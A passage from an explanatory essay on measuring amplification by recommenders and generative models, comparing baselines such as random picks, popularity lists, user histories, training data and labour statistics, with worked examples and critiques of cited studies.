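| The viewer, if recommendations were switched off today | 10% |
| The viewer, if YouTube had never recommended anything | 5% |

The paired-account method compares the twin with the viewer and finds deamplification of 40%. But recommendations have doubled the viewer's present consumption of extreme videos, from 10% to 20%, and over the years they have quadrupled it, from 5%. All three results are compatible, so a company could truthfully report only the first. Researchers can observe the first two rows with test accounts and viewing records. Measuring the third would require an experiment with real viewers, and nobody can recover the fourth for someone who has already used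 the site for years.

A study can still identify a short-run effect without explaining where preferences came from. The four accounts had watched the same 60 videos, so any influence of earlier recommendations on that history was the same for all of them. That influence can't explain why the three twins' later viewing differed from one another's and from the person's. The experiment therefore gives good evidence on the narrower question of what happens when someone with an established taste stops choosing and lets YouTube choose the next 60 videos. This is close to what happens under autoplay, and the result contradicts the popular belief that a viewer who leaves YouTube running ends up watching more extreme videos.

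A claim that stays within the evidence might read: "In early 2023, accounts with the histories of heavy far-right viewers followed YouTube's recommendations to videos that were less partisan than the ones those viewers themselves went on to watch." This claim leaves open whether YouTube helped make those people heavy viewers.

The objection that earlier recommendations shaped users' preferences also needs evidence. People also acquire political tastes from family, television and other websites, and no viewing record could disprove the claim that every preference came from earlier recommendations. Researchers can test the claim by changing what people are recommended and seeing whether they later want different things.

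### Experiments that change the recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, involving 8,883 people, that separated the recommender's effects from users' own preferences on a site built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video. The other participants received two from each side.

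The slanted lists changed what people watched. Among liberals, the liberal share of chosen videos was 6 percentage points higher than with balanced lists, and among conservatives it was 12 points lower. Random clicking would have produced a change of about 12 points. People's preferences also mattered. With either kind of list, they chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by chance. The experiment could separate the two influences because the researchers controlled the lists and the participants chose the videos.

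In most comparisons, the slanted lists had no detectable effect on opinions about the policy, trust in the media or feelings about the other party. The exceptions were small. Conservatives in one experiment moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the difference had no measurable effect on their views.

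When the recommendation lists were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video went on to choose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one. This difference vanished when the lists were balanced, so the first video had changed what the site offered them but apparently not their preferences.

This is evidence against rapid changes in preference, but it is little evidence about slow ones. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, while the objection concerns years of use. The recommendations also did not adapt to each person's history. Gauthier and colleagues randomised feeds on X for seven weeks and found that the ranking changed some political opinions and led people to follow new accounts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed effects of long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group.

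A stronger test would randomly assign new users to one of two recommenders for several months, then move everyone to the same one and compare what they search for, subscribe to and choose. Any lasting difference between the groups would reflect preferences that the first recommender had helped to create. The test would probably need a platform's cooperation, because outside researchers would struggle to recruit enough people. Liu and colleagues had difficulty doing so even for sessions of under half an hour.

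TikTok's For You feed gives users less choice, because the app selects nearly everything in it. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes 323 week-long runs with test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia between April and November 2024. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days watching what the For You feed supplied. The baseline for a Republican account was therefore a Democratic account with equivalent training.

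Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more that opposed theirs. Both figures appear to be percentage-point differences. Among videos that took a side, 17.1% of those shown to Democratic accounts favoured the Republicans, while 8.1% of those shown to Republican accounts favoured the Democrats. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking Democrats.

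Because the accounts had no tastes, the imbalance can't reflect differences between what Republicans and Democrats want to watch. It could still reflect what other TikTok users like. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore built 48 models of a feed driven only by visible popularity, such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The actual imbalance was substantially larger than these models predicted.

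A form of the objection about preferences applies here too, since a video gets plays and likes partly because TikTok has shown it to people. If the app had favoured Republican videos in the past, their higher counts would make the popularity models lean Republican too, and the comparison would understate the app's influence. The researchers could also classify only the 26% of recommendations that had transcripts, although they checked how representative those were. Their result is good evidence that visible popularity does not account for the skew, but they could not determine whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

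## Random picks, popular items and user history as baselines

The YouTube and TikTok studies needed test accounts or volunteers on a live platform. Researchers can also take a dataset of which users watched, rated or liked which items, run recommenders on it, and compare the output with a baseline from the same data. The usual baselines are random picks from the catalogue, a list of the most popular items, and each user's own history.

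### What each baseline holds fixed

A random baseline compares a recommender's picks with the catalogue it draws from. If 10% of the films in a catalogue show torture, about 10% of a long random list will too, so a recommender whose lists contain 15% amplifies torture by 50% relative to what is available. Every film counts equally, whether it is a blockbuster or has never been watched. This comparison can show whether a recommender favours a kind of content, but because people don't choose films at random, it provides little evidence about whether they see more of that content than they otherwise would.

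A popularity list holds the audience's overall taste fixed and ignores individual taste, so comparing a personalised recommender with it shows what personalisation changes. The researcher has to decide what "popular" means, because the most watched films of all time, the highest-rated films and this week's most watched films can contain quite different amounts of torture.

A user-history baseline compares recommendations with a person's past choices, including any that earlier recommendations prompted. A recommender that reproduces the proportions in that history scores zero for amplification, even if the person watches little except torture.

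### Content warnings on films and fan fiction

In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Amelia Kovacs and colleagues used all three baselines to test whether recommenders steer people towards material that some would rather avoid, such as animal deaths or self-harm. They combined records of what people liked with content warnings written by the same kinds of audience.

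| | Films | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Record of preferences | Ratings on MovieLens, from 0.5 to 5 stars | Public likes ("kudos") on Archive of Our Own |
| Source of warnings | Users' votes on the website Does the Dog Die? | Tags on each work, which earlier researchers had sorted into categories |
| Works | 32,604 | 306,111 |
| Users | 162,541 | 1,304,303 |
| Ratings or likes | 22.9 million | 45.9 million |
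| Types of warning | 137 | 36 |
| What counts as a user's history | The quarter of films the user rated highest | Every work the user publicly liked |

The researchers tested four algorithms. One picked at random from works the user had not yet rated or liked. Another recommended the most popular works, ranking films by average rating and fan fiction by number of public likes. The other two personalised their recommendations using matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each work with a short list of numbers and adjusts those numbers until they reproduce the known preferences. They used a version called SVD for the star ratings and ALS for fan fiction, where a missing like may mean that the reader disliked the work or never saw it.

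The researchers drew 1,000 random users from each dataset and generated 100 recommendations for each user with each algorithm. They calculated an amplification ratio for every warning by dividing the warning's share of the recommendations by its share of the user's history and subtracting one. History is therefore the baseline, while the random and popular lists are other recommenders whose scores can be compared with the personalised ones.

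For films, the popularity list amplified warnings the most. Random picks contained fewer warnings than users' histories, and SVD's recommendations contained even fewer. For fan fiction, random picks amplified warnings the most overall, although the popularity list slightly exceeded them for pornography. ALS amplified warnings the least, and its lists contained fewer than users' histories. In what they call a preliminary analysis, Kovacs and colleagues conclude that the personalised algorithms do not amplify warnings compared with the simpler ones.

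The paper suggests that random picks did worse on fan fiction because warnings are more common there, at 5.26% of all possible pairs of work and warning, compared with 3.49% for films. But the metric divides by the rate of warnings in each user's history, so a high rate in the catalogue can't produce amplification unless the rate in users' histories is lower.

### How well the algorithms worked

A recommender that can't find what people like is weak evidence about one that can. The researchers hid a tenth of each user's ratings or likes and checked how many of the works the user had liked appeared among 100 recommendations:

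| Algorithm | Liked films found | Liked fan fiction found |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 0.22% | 0.33% |
| Popularity list | 0.08% | 1.07% |
| Personalised (SVD or ALS) | 0.88% | 0.26% |

Low figures are normal in this kind of test, which counts a good recommendation as a miss if the user never came across the work. But the same problem affects random picks, and on fan fiction they included more of the hidden works than ALS's recommendations did. The share of recommendations that were hits was only slightly higher for ALS. Its lists contained far fewer warnings than random picks did, but these results give little reason to think that this is because it predicts readers' tastes well. The researchers also ran this test on a tenth of the fan-fiction works but measured amplification with a model trained on all of them, so the accuracy of the model behind the main result is unknown.

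More accurate algorithms might behave differently. Muñoz, Barba-Rojas and colleagues, in *The Role of Recommendation Algorithms in the Formation of Disinformation Networks*, simulated 12 algorithms on three years of Twitter data and found that the more accurate ones tended to produce more tightly connected networks of disinformation accounts. They studied ties between accounts, not the share of sensitive items in a list, so their result is only a hint that a more accurate film recommender would amplify sensitive items more.

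The film popularity list did worse than random picks, which suggests that it was not a list of widely watched films. A film can get a high average rating from a few enthusiasts. The result therefore applies to highly rated films, and a list of the most watched films might have contained more or fewer warnings.

Kovacs and colleagues write that the popularity list amplified warnings because a high proportion of warnings go with greater popularity. Their table of the ten most common film warnings seems to contradict this. For seven of the ten, films with the warning had lower average ratings than films without it, including blood or gore and kidnapping (both 0.15 stars lower). Only alcohol abuse, hospital scenes and sad endings went with higher ratings. The other 127 warnings might show the opposite pattern and so explain the overall score, which gives every warning equal weight. But they can't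 explain the separate result for blood and gore, where the popularity list again scored highest of the three film algorithms. Perhaps the 100 top-rated films differ from the rest of the catalogue, which the researchers could check by listing them.

### Missing labels and invented items

Nobody had voted on 79% of the film and warning pairs, and the 3.49% figure counts all of these as free of the warning. Among pairs on which at least three-quarters of voters agreed, the warning applied to 17%. People probably vote mostly on films they have heard of, so a random list will include many obscure films that look harmless because nobody has checked them. If the amplification scores also count missing votes as no warning, this could explain much of the apparent deamplification by random picks.

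Fan-fiction histories are incomplete because only about 56% of likes came from identifiable accounts, and the rest came mostly from guests. If readers log out before liking explicit stories, their public histories would be milder than what they actually read, and any recommender compared with those histories would seem to amplify explicit content more than it does.

The formula also fails when a user's history contains no works with a given warning, because it would divide by zero. The researchers avoided this by adding one invented work with the warning to the history. The average fan-fiction reader in the data had liked about 35 works, so the invented one raises the baseline from zero to 1 in 36, or 2.8%. If no recommended works have the warning either, the score is −100%, although nothing has changed for the reader. If one in 100 has it, the score is still −64%, although the reader's exposure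 has increased. For someone with 500 likes, none with the warning, the same recommendations would score about +400%.

These cases are common because most warnings are rare. Body-shaming appears on 67 of the 306,111 works, so nearly every reader needs an invented work for it. It still counts as much towards a reader's average score as pornography, which appears on 57% of works. An algorithm that recommends no works with rare warnings will therefore seem to deamplify those warnings strongly, even for people who had never encountered them. This may partly explain why the personalised algorithms scored so low.

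### Why averaging ratios misleads

Even with complete histories and perfect labels, random picks can appear to amplify exposure even when they leave the average unchanged. In an invented example, 10% of the catalogue is flagged with a warning. Flagged items make up 2% of one user's history and 18% of another's, and both users receive random picks. The table also includes a personalised recommender that gives each user a share of flagged items one-fifth higher than in their history.

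| | User A | User B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of history | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Flagged share of random picks | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Amplification by random picks | +400% | −44% | **+178%** |
| Flagged share of personalised list | 2.4% | 21.6% | 12% |
| Amplification by personalised list | +20% | +20% | **+20%** |

Before subtracting one, the ratios for random picks are 5 and 0.56, which average 2.78. The averaged ratios make random picks seem to amplify far more than the personalised list, even though, across the two users, random picks contain as many flagged items as the histories do and the personalised list contains more.

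A percentage change from a user's baseline can't fall below −100% but has no upper limit, so users with small baselines dominate the average. Suppose everyone receives the same share *c* of flagged items, and each user's history contains a share *h*. The average of the ratios *c*/*h* is then larger than *c* divided by the average *h*, unless *h* is the same for everyone. The more users differ, the more amplification the average shows. A personalised recommender is largely unaffected because its lists vary with users' histories.

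The same thing happens when researchers average over warnings for a single user. If a user's history has 2% of one warning and 18% of another, and random picks have 10% of each, the average is also +178%. Kovacs and colleagues calculated each user's overall score this way, so some of the amplification they found for random picks on fan fiction may come from the averaging. The invented items often lower scores while the averaging raises them, and readers can't tell from the published averages which effect is larger. Because the data and code are public, anyone could recalculate the result by dividing the average share in the recommendations by the average share in the histories. In the invented example, that gives 0% for random picks and +20% for the personalised list.

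### Calibration and the history baseline

The idea that recommendations should match a person's history owes much to *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018). In its example, someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, so a calibrated list would contain about 70% romance and 30% action.

Recommenders depart from these proportions because their designers train them to be accurate. Suppose the only data available is this person's history of 70% romance and 30% action. A recommender that always predicts romance will be right 70% of the time. One that predicts romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). The most accurate list is therefore all romance, which amplifies romance by 43% relative to the history and removes action.

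Knowing more about individual films doesn't necessarily help. Using MovieLens data, Steck estimated that the tenth most likely romance is about 1/2.1 as likely a choice as the top one, and assumed that the top film in each genre is equally likely within its genre. For this viewer:

*Chance of the tenth romance ÷ chance of the top action film* = (1 ÷ 2.1) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.1

A recommender that fills each place in a list of ten with the film a user is most likely to watch would list only romances if even the tenth romance were slightly more likely to be watched than the best action film. Personalisation can therefore amplify a user's main interest without any preference for sensational content.

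Steck measured the mismatch between a history and a list with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*Mismatch* = sum over genres of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is a genre's share of the history and *q* is its share of the recommendations. The result is zero when the two match. To avoid dividing by zero when a genre is missing from the recommendations, Steck replaced *q* with a blend of 99% *q* and 1% *p*. Unlike an invented item, the blend doesn't change the history, and a genre absent from both adds nothing to the mismatch. But the formula doesn't show direction, since a list with too much horror can have the same mismatch as one with too little. An amplification claim therefore still needs a ratio or difference for the content in question.

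Steck then reordered a recommender's output to balance predicted accuracy against mismatch. In lists of ten films, a moderate setting cut the mismatch by about 60%, while the share of hidden films that the recommender found fell only from 20.9% to 19.9%. A setting close to full calibration reduced that share to 9%. A company that wants recommendations to match users' histories may therefore have to accept less accurate predictions.

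Steck proposed calibration as a goal for designers, which is a stronger claim than using a person's history as a baseline, and he warned that it could keep people in a filter bubble. To counter this, he suggested mixing the history with either an equal share for every genre or the average tastes of all users. Researchers could use the same mixture as a baseline, but they would have to report the proportions, because these would partly determine the result.

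In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) trace a similar idea to a 2011 method that matched the popularity of recommended items to that of a user's past choices. They caution that old preferences may no longer apply. Lin (2024) describes a reader with a ten-year history who read spy thrillers for seven years, then historical novels, and mainly science fiction for the last two years. If she read only one genre at a time and the same number of books each year, science fiction makes up 20% of her whole history but 100% of the last two years. A recommendation list that is half science fiction amplifies the genre by 150% relative to her whole history and deamplifies it by 50% relative to the last two years. A study that uses history as a baseline should therefore state how far back that history goes.

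### Misinformation and the meaning of "popular"

A popularity list depends heavily on whose choices it counts. *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* (Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador, 2021) compared five algorithms on posts by 2,921 Twitter users who had each shared at least one false claim about COVID-19. The algorithms were random picks, a popularity list, matrix factorisation and two "nearest neighbour" methods. One of these methods recommends what similar users have shared, and the other recommends items similar to those the user has shared.

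Misinformation was rare even in these users' timelines, so the researchers also built versions of the data in which it made up about 20%, 50% or 80% of each user's items, mainly by discarding other posts. In the 20% version, misinformation made up the entire popularity list and 98.4% of the top ten recommendations from matrix factorisation, compared with 21.3% from the similar-users method. In the unaltered data, only matrix factorisation and the similar-users method recommended notable amounts of misinformation, while the popularity list did not.

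The reversal comes largely from how the researchers built the dataset. To reach 20%, they cut the number of items from about a million to 28,000. They had also selected users who shared claims on a fact-checkers' list, so once most other posts were gone, many of the users had those claims in common. "Popular" then meant popular among people who had spread the same falsehoods. The resulting dataset is a plausible model of a small conspiracy community but a poor model of Twitter as a whole.

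Fernández and colleagues compared recommendations with histories by subtraction, which avoids the problem with averaging ratios. For the two users in the earlier example, random picks would give differences of +8 and −8 percentage points, which average to zero. The researchers subtracted the recommendations from the history, so a negative number in their results means amplification.

In a second simulated round, users of the 20% version accepted their top three recommendations, and the algorithms learned from those choices. Misinformation then made up 35.5% of the similar-users method's recommendations if users had accepted its own suggestions, and 76.2% if they had accepted those of matrix factorisation. The same algorithm can therefore give very different results depending on which recommender shaped the histories it learns from.

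Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, used two other Twitter datasets without changing the amount of misinformation in them. In their simulations, algorithms that relied on popularity or social connections contributed the most to the spread of misinformation. The simulations tracked items as users passed them on, so a popular false story could spread far even if it made up little of any one recommendation list.

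### Same-day baselines for news

News goes out of date so quickly that random picks from a whole catalogue are almost useless as a baseline. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a mobile news app using its internal records from January to June 2026. For 11,440 clicks, the records included a list of articles the app had recommended to the same user on the same day. Park checked how often the clicked article was on that list, then repeated the calculation with other lists of the same length.

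| List | Clicks on an article in the list | User's actual list relative to this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The user's actual recommendations | 11.29% | – |
| Articles most often recommended to other users that day | 9.52% | +19% |
| Random draw from all articles recommended to anyone that day | 9.13% | +24% |
| Most clicked articles of the previous day | 8.85% | +28% |

The personalised lists did modestly better than every alternative. Compared with a random draw from the full dataset, they would have looked roughly 700 times better, mostly because they contained that day's news. The dataset contains 128,385 articles and the average list had about 21, so a random list would include a given article about 0.016% of the time.

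Even the same-day draw misses part of the recommender's influence. Its pool contains only articles the app had recommended to somebody, so if the app never recommended local news, the baseline would contain none either. The previous day's clicks don't have this limitation, but they favour yesterday's stories. Park also could not tell whether a recommendation came before the click, and headline sections led readers to 65% of the articles they clicked.

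These percentages measure how well the lists match what people click, not whether the app amplifies any kind of article. To test whether it amplifies crime stories, for example, a researcher could compare the share of crime stories in each user's list with their share of everything the app published that day.

Park's audit also shows how a short history can distort a comparison. The recommended articles were spread more evenly across news categories than the articles people clicked, by 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. But five clicked articles can't cover as many categories as a list of 100 can. When Park repeatedly cut each user's recommendations to the number of articles that user had clicked, the gap was only 0.032 among people with at least five clicks. A researcher who compares 100 film recommendations with a history of 35 films could make the same adjustment.

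Another check is to shuffle the preferences among users. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had selected in the app. When Park shuffled the selections, the figure was still 62%, because many people select and read the same popular categories. The 77% is therefore weaker evidence of individual taste than it seems. The same check would work for content warnings, by comparing each user's recommendations with another user's history as well as their own.

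## Training data and population statistics as baselines for generative models

A film recommender picks from a catalogue, so researchers can compare its picks with random ones. A generative model makes new items, and there is no catalogue to draw from. If someone asks an image generator for a photo of an engineer, the picture will usually show a man or a woman even though the prompt specified neither. Suppose 10% of such pictures show women. Researchers who want to know whether the model has amplified a stereotype use four baselines:

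| Baseline | What a gap between output and baseline means |
|---|---|
| The model's training data | The skew is stronger or weaker than in the material the model learned from |
| Official statistics, such as a labour survey | The output misrepresents who does the job |
| What people believe about the job | The output is more or less stereotyped than people's own picture of it |
| An equal split | The output favours one gender |

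### The comparison with training data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the comparison with training data. It studied models that label photographs rather than generate them. One model named the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking, but the model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of the new images it labelled as cooking. The new images came from the same collection, so an accurate model would have stayed near 66%. Women's share rose by 18 percentage points, a relative increase of 27%, and men's share fell by roughly half.

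The share of the gender already in the majority rose by an average of 5.0 points across 212 activities, and by 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in a second dataset. The increase tended to be larger for activities and objects with a strong skew in the training data. Part of the cause is probably the same reward for accuracy that produced Steck's all-romance film list.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reanalysed the second dataset and found several flaws in this measure. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure classes ovens as a male object. But men are 71% of the people in the dataset overall, so ovens appear with women more often than most objects do. The model's predictions lowered men's share for ovens by 10 percentage points, which the measure counted as a fall in bias even though the association between women and ovens had grown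 stronger.

The measure also mixes up two kinds of mistake. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the model's predictions. The model might be adding keyboards to pictures of men, or labelling people near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky calculate the two separately:

*Group to object* = how often the model predicts the object in images of the group − how often it is really there

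*Object to group* = how often the model predicts the group in images with the object − how often it is really there

Both calculations reverse the sign for objects that are less common with a group than chance would suggest, so a positive result always means a stronger association. For keyboards, the first calculation shows that the model predicted them in only 0.20% of images of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. The second shows that it labelled the person as a man in 78% of images with keyboards, when the true figure was 70%. The amplification therefore came from the model's gender predictions, and a developer could remove it by not predicting gender.

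The model's classification cut-off accounted for nearly all of the average amplification in this dataset. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. After Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the totals matched, average amplification on the test images fell from 4.0 points to 0.1.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the directional measure in *BRIDGE the Gap* to study software that marks school science answers. They measure the gap in high scores between English learners and other students in the software's marks, then subtract the same gap in the human marks used to train it. High-scoring English learners wrote less than 1% of the answers, so the software had few examples of good answers in a learner's English and tended to mark such answers down. Training data is a reasonable baseline here because the software ought to reproduce the human mark for each answer.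 However, if the human markers were unfair to English learners, the subtraction would hide that unfairness.

### Stable Diffusion and its captions

No such correct answer exists for the gender of an unspecified engineer. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, nevertheless compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the public collection of captioned images behind it. They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each combination. For each occupation they also drew 500 training images at random from those whose captions mentioned it. Software classified the gender of the person in each image, and the researchers calculated:

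*Amplification* = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification is |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. The bars give each percentage's distance from 50, whether it is above or below. In the researchers' example, women are 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of those in the training images. The distances are 40 and 25, so the amplification is 15 percentage points.

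Amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts. This is odd for a model trained to reproduce its data, and Seshadri and colleagues traced much of it to the captions. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, more often when it was unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, but only 30% of those for men. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender. For engineers whose captions did not mention gender either, T was 10, the same as G, so the amplification was zero. Among engineers whose captions did mention it, 40% were women.

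The same word can also mean different things in captions and prompts. Training captions with the word "president" include presidents of business associations and sports teams, while the model generated something like a head of state when given the word alone. The researchers therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were worded most like the prompt.

| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
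|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt that do not mention gender | 4.35 |

Using the original random captions as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. Many of those captions stated a gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that left gender out, which are a better test of what the model does when it has to supply a gender.

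Differences in wording thus account for about two-thirds of the original 12.57 points of amplification. The remaining amplification depends heavily on the prompt. With the closest matching, it was 1.11 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Portrait photos of attorneys showed mostly men, while photos of them at work showed mostly women. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have reported either result as the model's bias.

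### The equal split inside the formula

The formula has two baselines, the training images and an even 50% split. It subtracts the training images' distance from 50% from the generated images' distance from 50%, so it can mislead when the majority changes. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares images from several versions of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics. Women are 92% of hair stylists in the statistics and 31% in one version's images. With the labour figure in place of T, the formula gives 19 − 42 = −23, which looks like a large improvement, though women's share has fallen by 61 points. Women are 74% of teachers in the statistics and 17% in another version's images. Here the formula gives +9, as if the model had exaggerated a stereotype that it reversed. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose majority changed between training and generation, which avoids misleading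 scores but also keeps the most dramatic changes out of the average.

The formula can also miss a model that favours one gender in every job. In this invented example, one model adds women everywhere and another pushes each job towards its existing majority:

| | Women in the baseline | Women under model A | Women under model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Nurses | 80% | 95% | 95% |
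| Average amplification by the formula | – | 0 points | +15 points |

Model A shows 15 points more women than the baseline in both jobs, but its scores of −15 and +15 cancel out.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating two numbers for each group. It regresses the model's figures on the official ones to get an overall shift (how far a group is over- or under-represented in a typical occupation) and a slope (whether differences between occupations are larger or smaller than in reality). A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the differences. Model A has a shift, and model B has a steep slope.

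Four language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, generated more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. The models usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. Averaged over the models, white workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The models also exaggerated existing differences between jobs, making almost every housekeeper Hispanic. They can therefore both under-represent white workers overall and exaggerate racial stereotypes, and a single average would have hidden the exaggeration.

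*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had language models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men did in only 5. Many image generators instead depict men more often than women, so a claim that "AI" amplifies male or female stereotypes needs to specify the kind of model.

### Choosing the official statistics

Researchers who use official statistics as a baseline still have to choose a country, a year and a category, even though these statistics look like the most objective of the four baselines. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) uses Finnish statistics and notes that some jobs would fall into a different group elsewhere. Images from one generator, Ideogram, stayed within the Finnish range in all five groups of occupations. Only 3.2% of DALL·E 3's images showed women in jobs where Finnish women and men are about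 equally common, and only 46.8% did in jobs that are more than 90% female. DALL·E 3's gaps are so large that they would remain if another country's statistics were used, but Ideogram's images might fall outside that country's range.

Job titles rarely match survey categories exactly. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had to match "scientist" to a US category that covers the life, physical and social sciences together. Labour surveys also tend to record gender only as male or female, so they provide no baseline for how often a model should depict anyone else.

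The source of the figures needs checking too. For *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the researchers had four language models look up labour statistics for 75 professions, and took the median after confirming that the models' figures were close to one another. The models could still share a mistake, so anyone using such figures to judge language models should check at least a sample against the original tables.

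### What people believe

A model trained on text may learn what people write about a job more readily than who does it. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested this on four models released that year, all long since replaced. They used sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", which could refer to either person, and asked who was late. When the pronoun was "she", the models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job. When it was "he", they were 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male one.

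Kotek and colleagues compared these choices with two baselines: English speakers' ratings of how male or female each job seemed, and US labour statistics. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the jobs in the same order. For "he", the models' choices correlated at 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

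A rank correlation can't show amplification, because a model could exaggerate every job's skew and still keep the jobs in the right order. To test for amplification, the researchers plotted how often the models chose each job against its rating and its labour share. With "she", the models chose female-typed jobs more often than expected and male-typed jobs less often. They found no parallel effect for "he".

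Comparing a model's answers with labour statistics has a weakness. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and a model must say whether "she" in "she was late" refers to the nurse or the doctor. The model cannot choose the nurse 90% of the time and the doctor 40% of the time, because each answer names one person. If the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to have been late, the right proportion for the nurse is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. A model that always gives the likelier answer would choose the nurse every time. Some of the measured amplification may therefore come from the baseline, and some from models giving their best guess instead of a representative mix of answers.

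*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares the ages ChatGPT gives men and women in résumés. Official statistics and an equal split both give a baseline gap of about zero, because US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, being older raised the score more for men than for women.

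The article, published in *Nature*, describes this as algorithmic amplification, which is accurate relative to the census but may not be relative to online material. It also reports that female celebrities are 6.5 years younger than male ones in images on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Celebrity photographs are a poor match for résumés, but nobody outside OpenAI can make the proper comparison with ChatGPT's training data because the company has not published it. The census baseline is also incomplete. Figures on age by gender are not available for individual occupations, so a zero age gap within each job is an assumption.

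### One set of outputs, opposite results

Wang and Russakovsky used their directional measure to score one set of outputs against several baselines. They tested FitBERT, a model that fills in missing words, and measured which pronouns it associated with which occupations.

| Baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal split between "he" and "she" | +0.137 |
| Equal split between "he", "she" and "they" | +0.091 |
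| How often the pronouns occur with each job in Wikipedia, part of the training data | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

A company could use the last row to say, correctly on average, that its model makes jobs look less divided by gender than they are. But FitBERT also favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the association for some jobs and weakened it for others. These effects largely cancelled out, as with model A above.

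Changing the baseline makes an even larger difference for more recent models. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as the distance from whatever distribution the developer wants, and measures it with half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula Steck used for film genres. Two Llama models from Meta scored 0.0004 and 0.0008 against an equal split, which is practically no bias. Against US labour statistics, they scored 0.123 and 0.118, which the paper calls notable bias.

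These scores mostly measure how divided the American workforce is by gender, and do not show that the Llama models exaggerate stereotypes. The formula does not show the direction of a difference, and a model that treats every job as 50:50 will differ from the statistics wherever the workforce is uneven. For a job in which 90% of workers are men, such a model scores 0.18. The two Llama models averaged 0.20 and 0.18 on male-dominated jobs, and close to zero on balanced ones. In the terms used here, they deamplified the division in the workforce. Shrestha and Srinivasan then trained the models towards the labour figures, which cut the models' bias, measured against those figures, by more than half. The same training necessarily moved the models away from an equal split, so a researcher who used an equal split as the baseline would report that it had introduced bias.

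The method may also partly explain the near-perfect 50:50 split. The researchers compared how well each model predicted pairs of sentences that differed in a gendered word. If they averaged the prediction error over the words in a sentence, as is common, this would shrink real differences. In a ten-word sentence, a male version that is 2.7 times as probable as the female one should count as 73% male, but the averaged score would give 52.5%. Tests that count the men and women in generated text, as *More Women, Same Stereotypes* does, find splits that are far from even.

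### The dispute over matching

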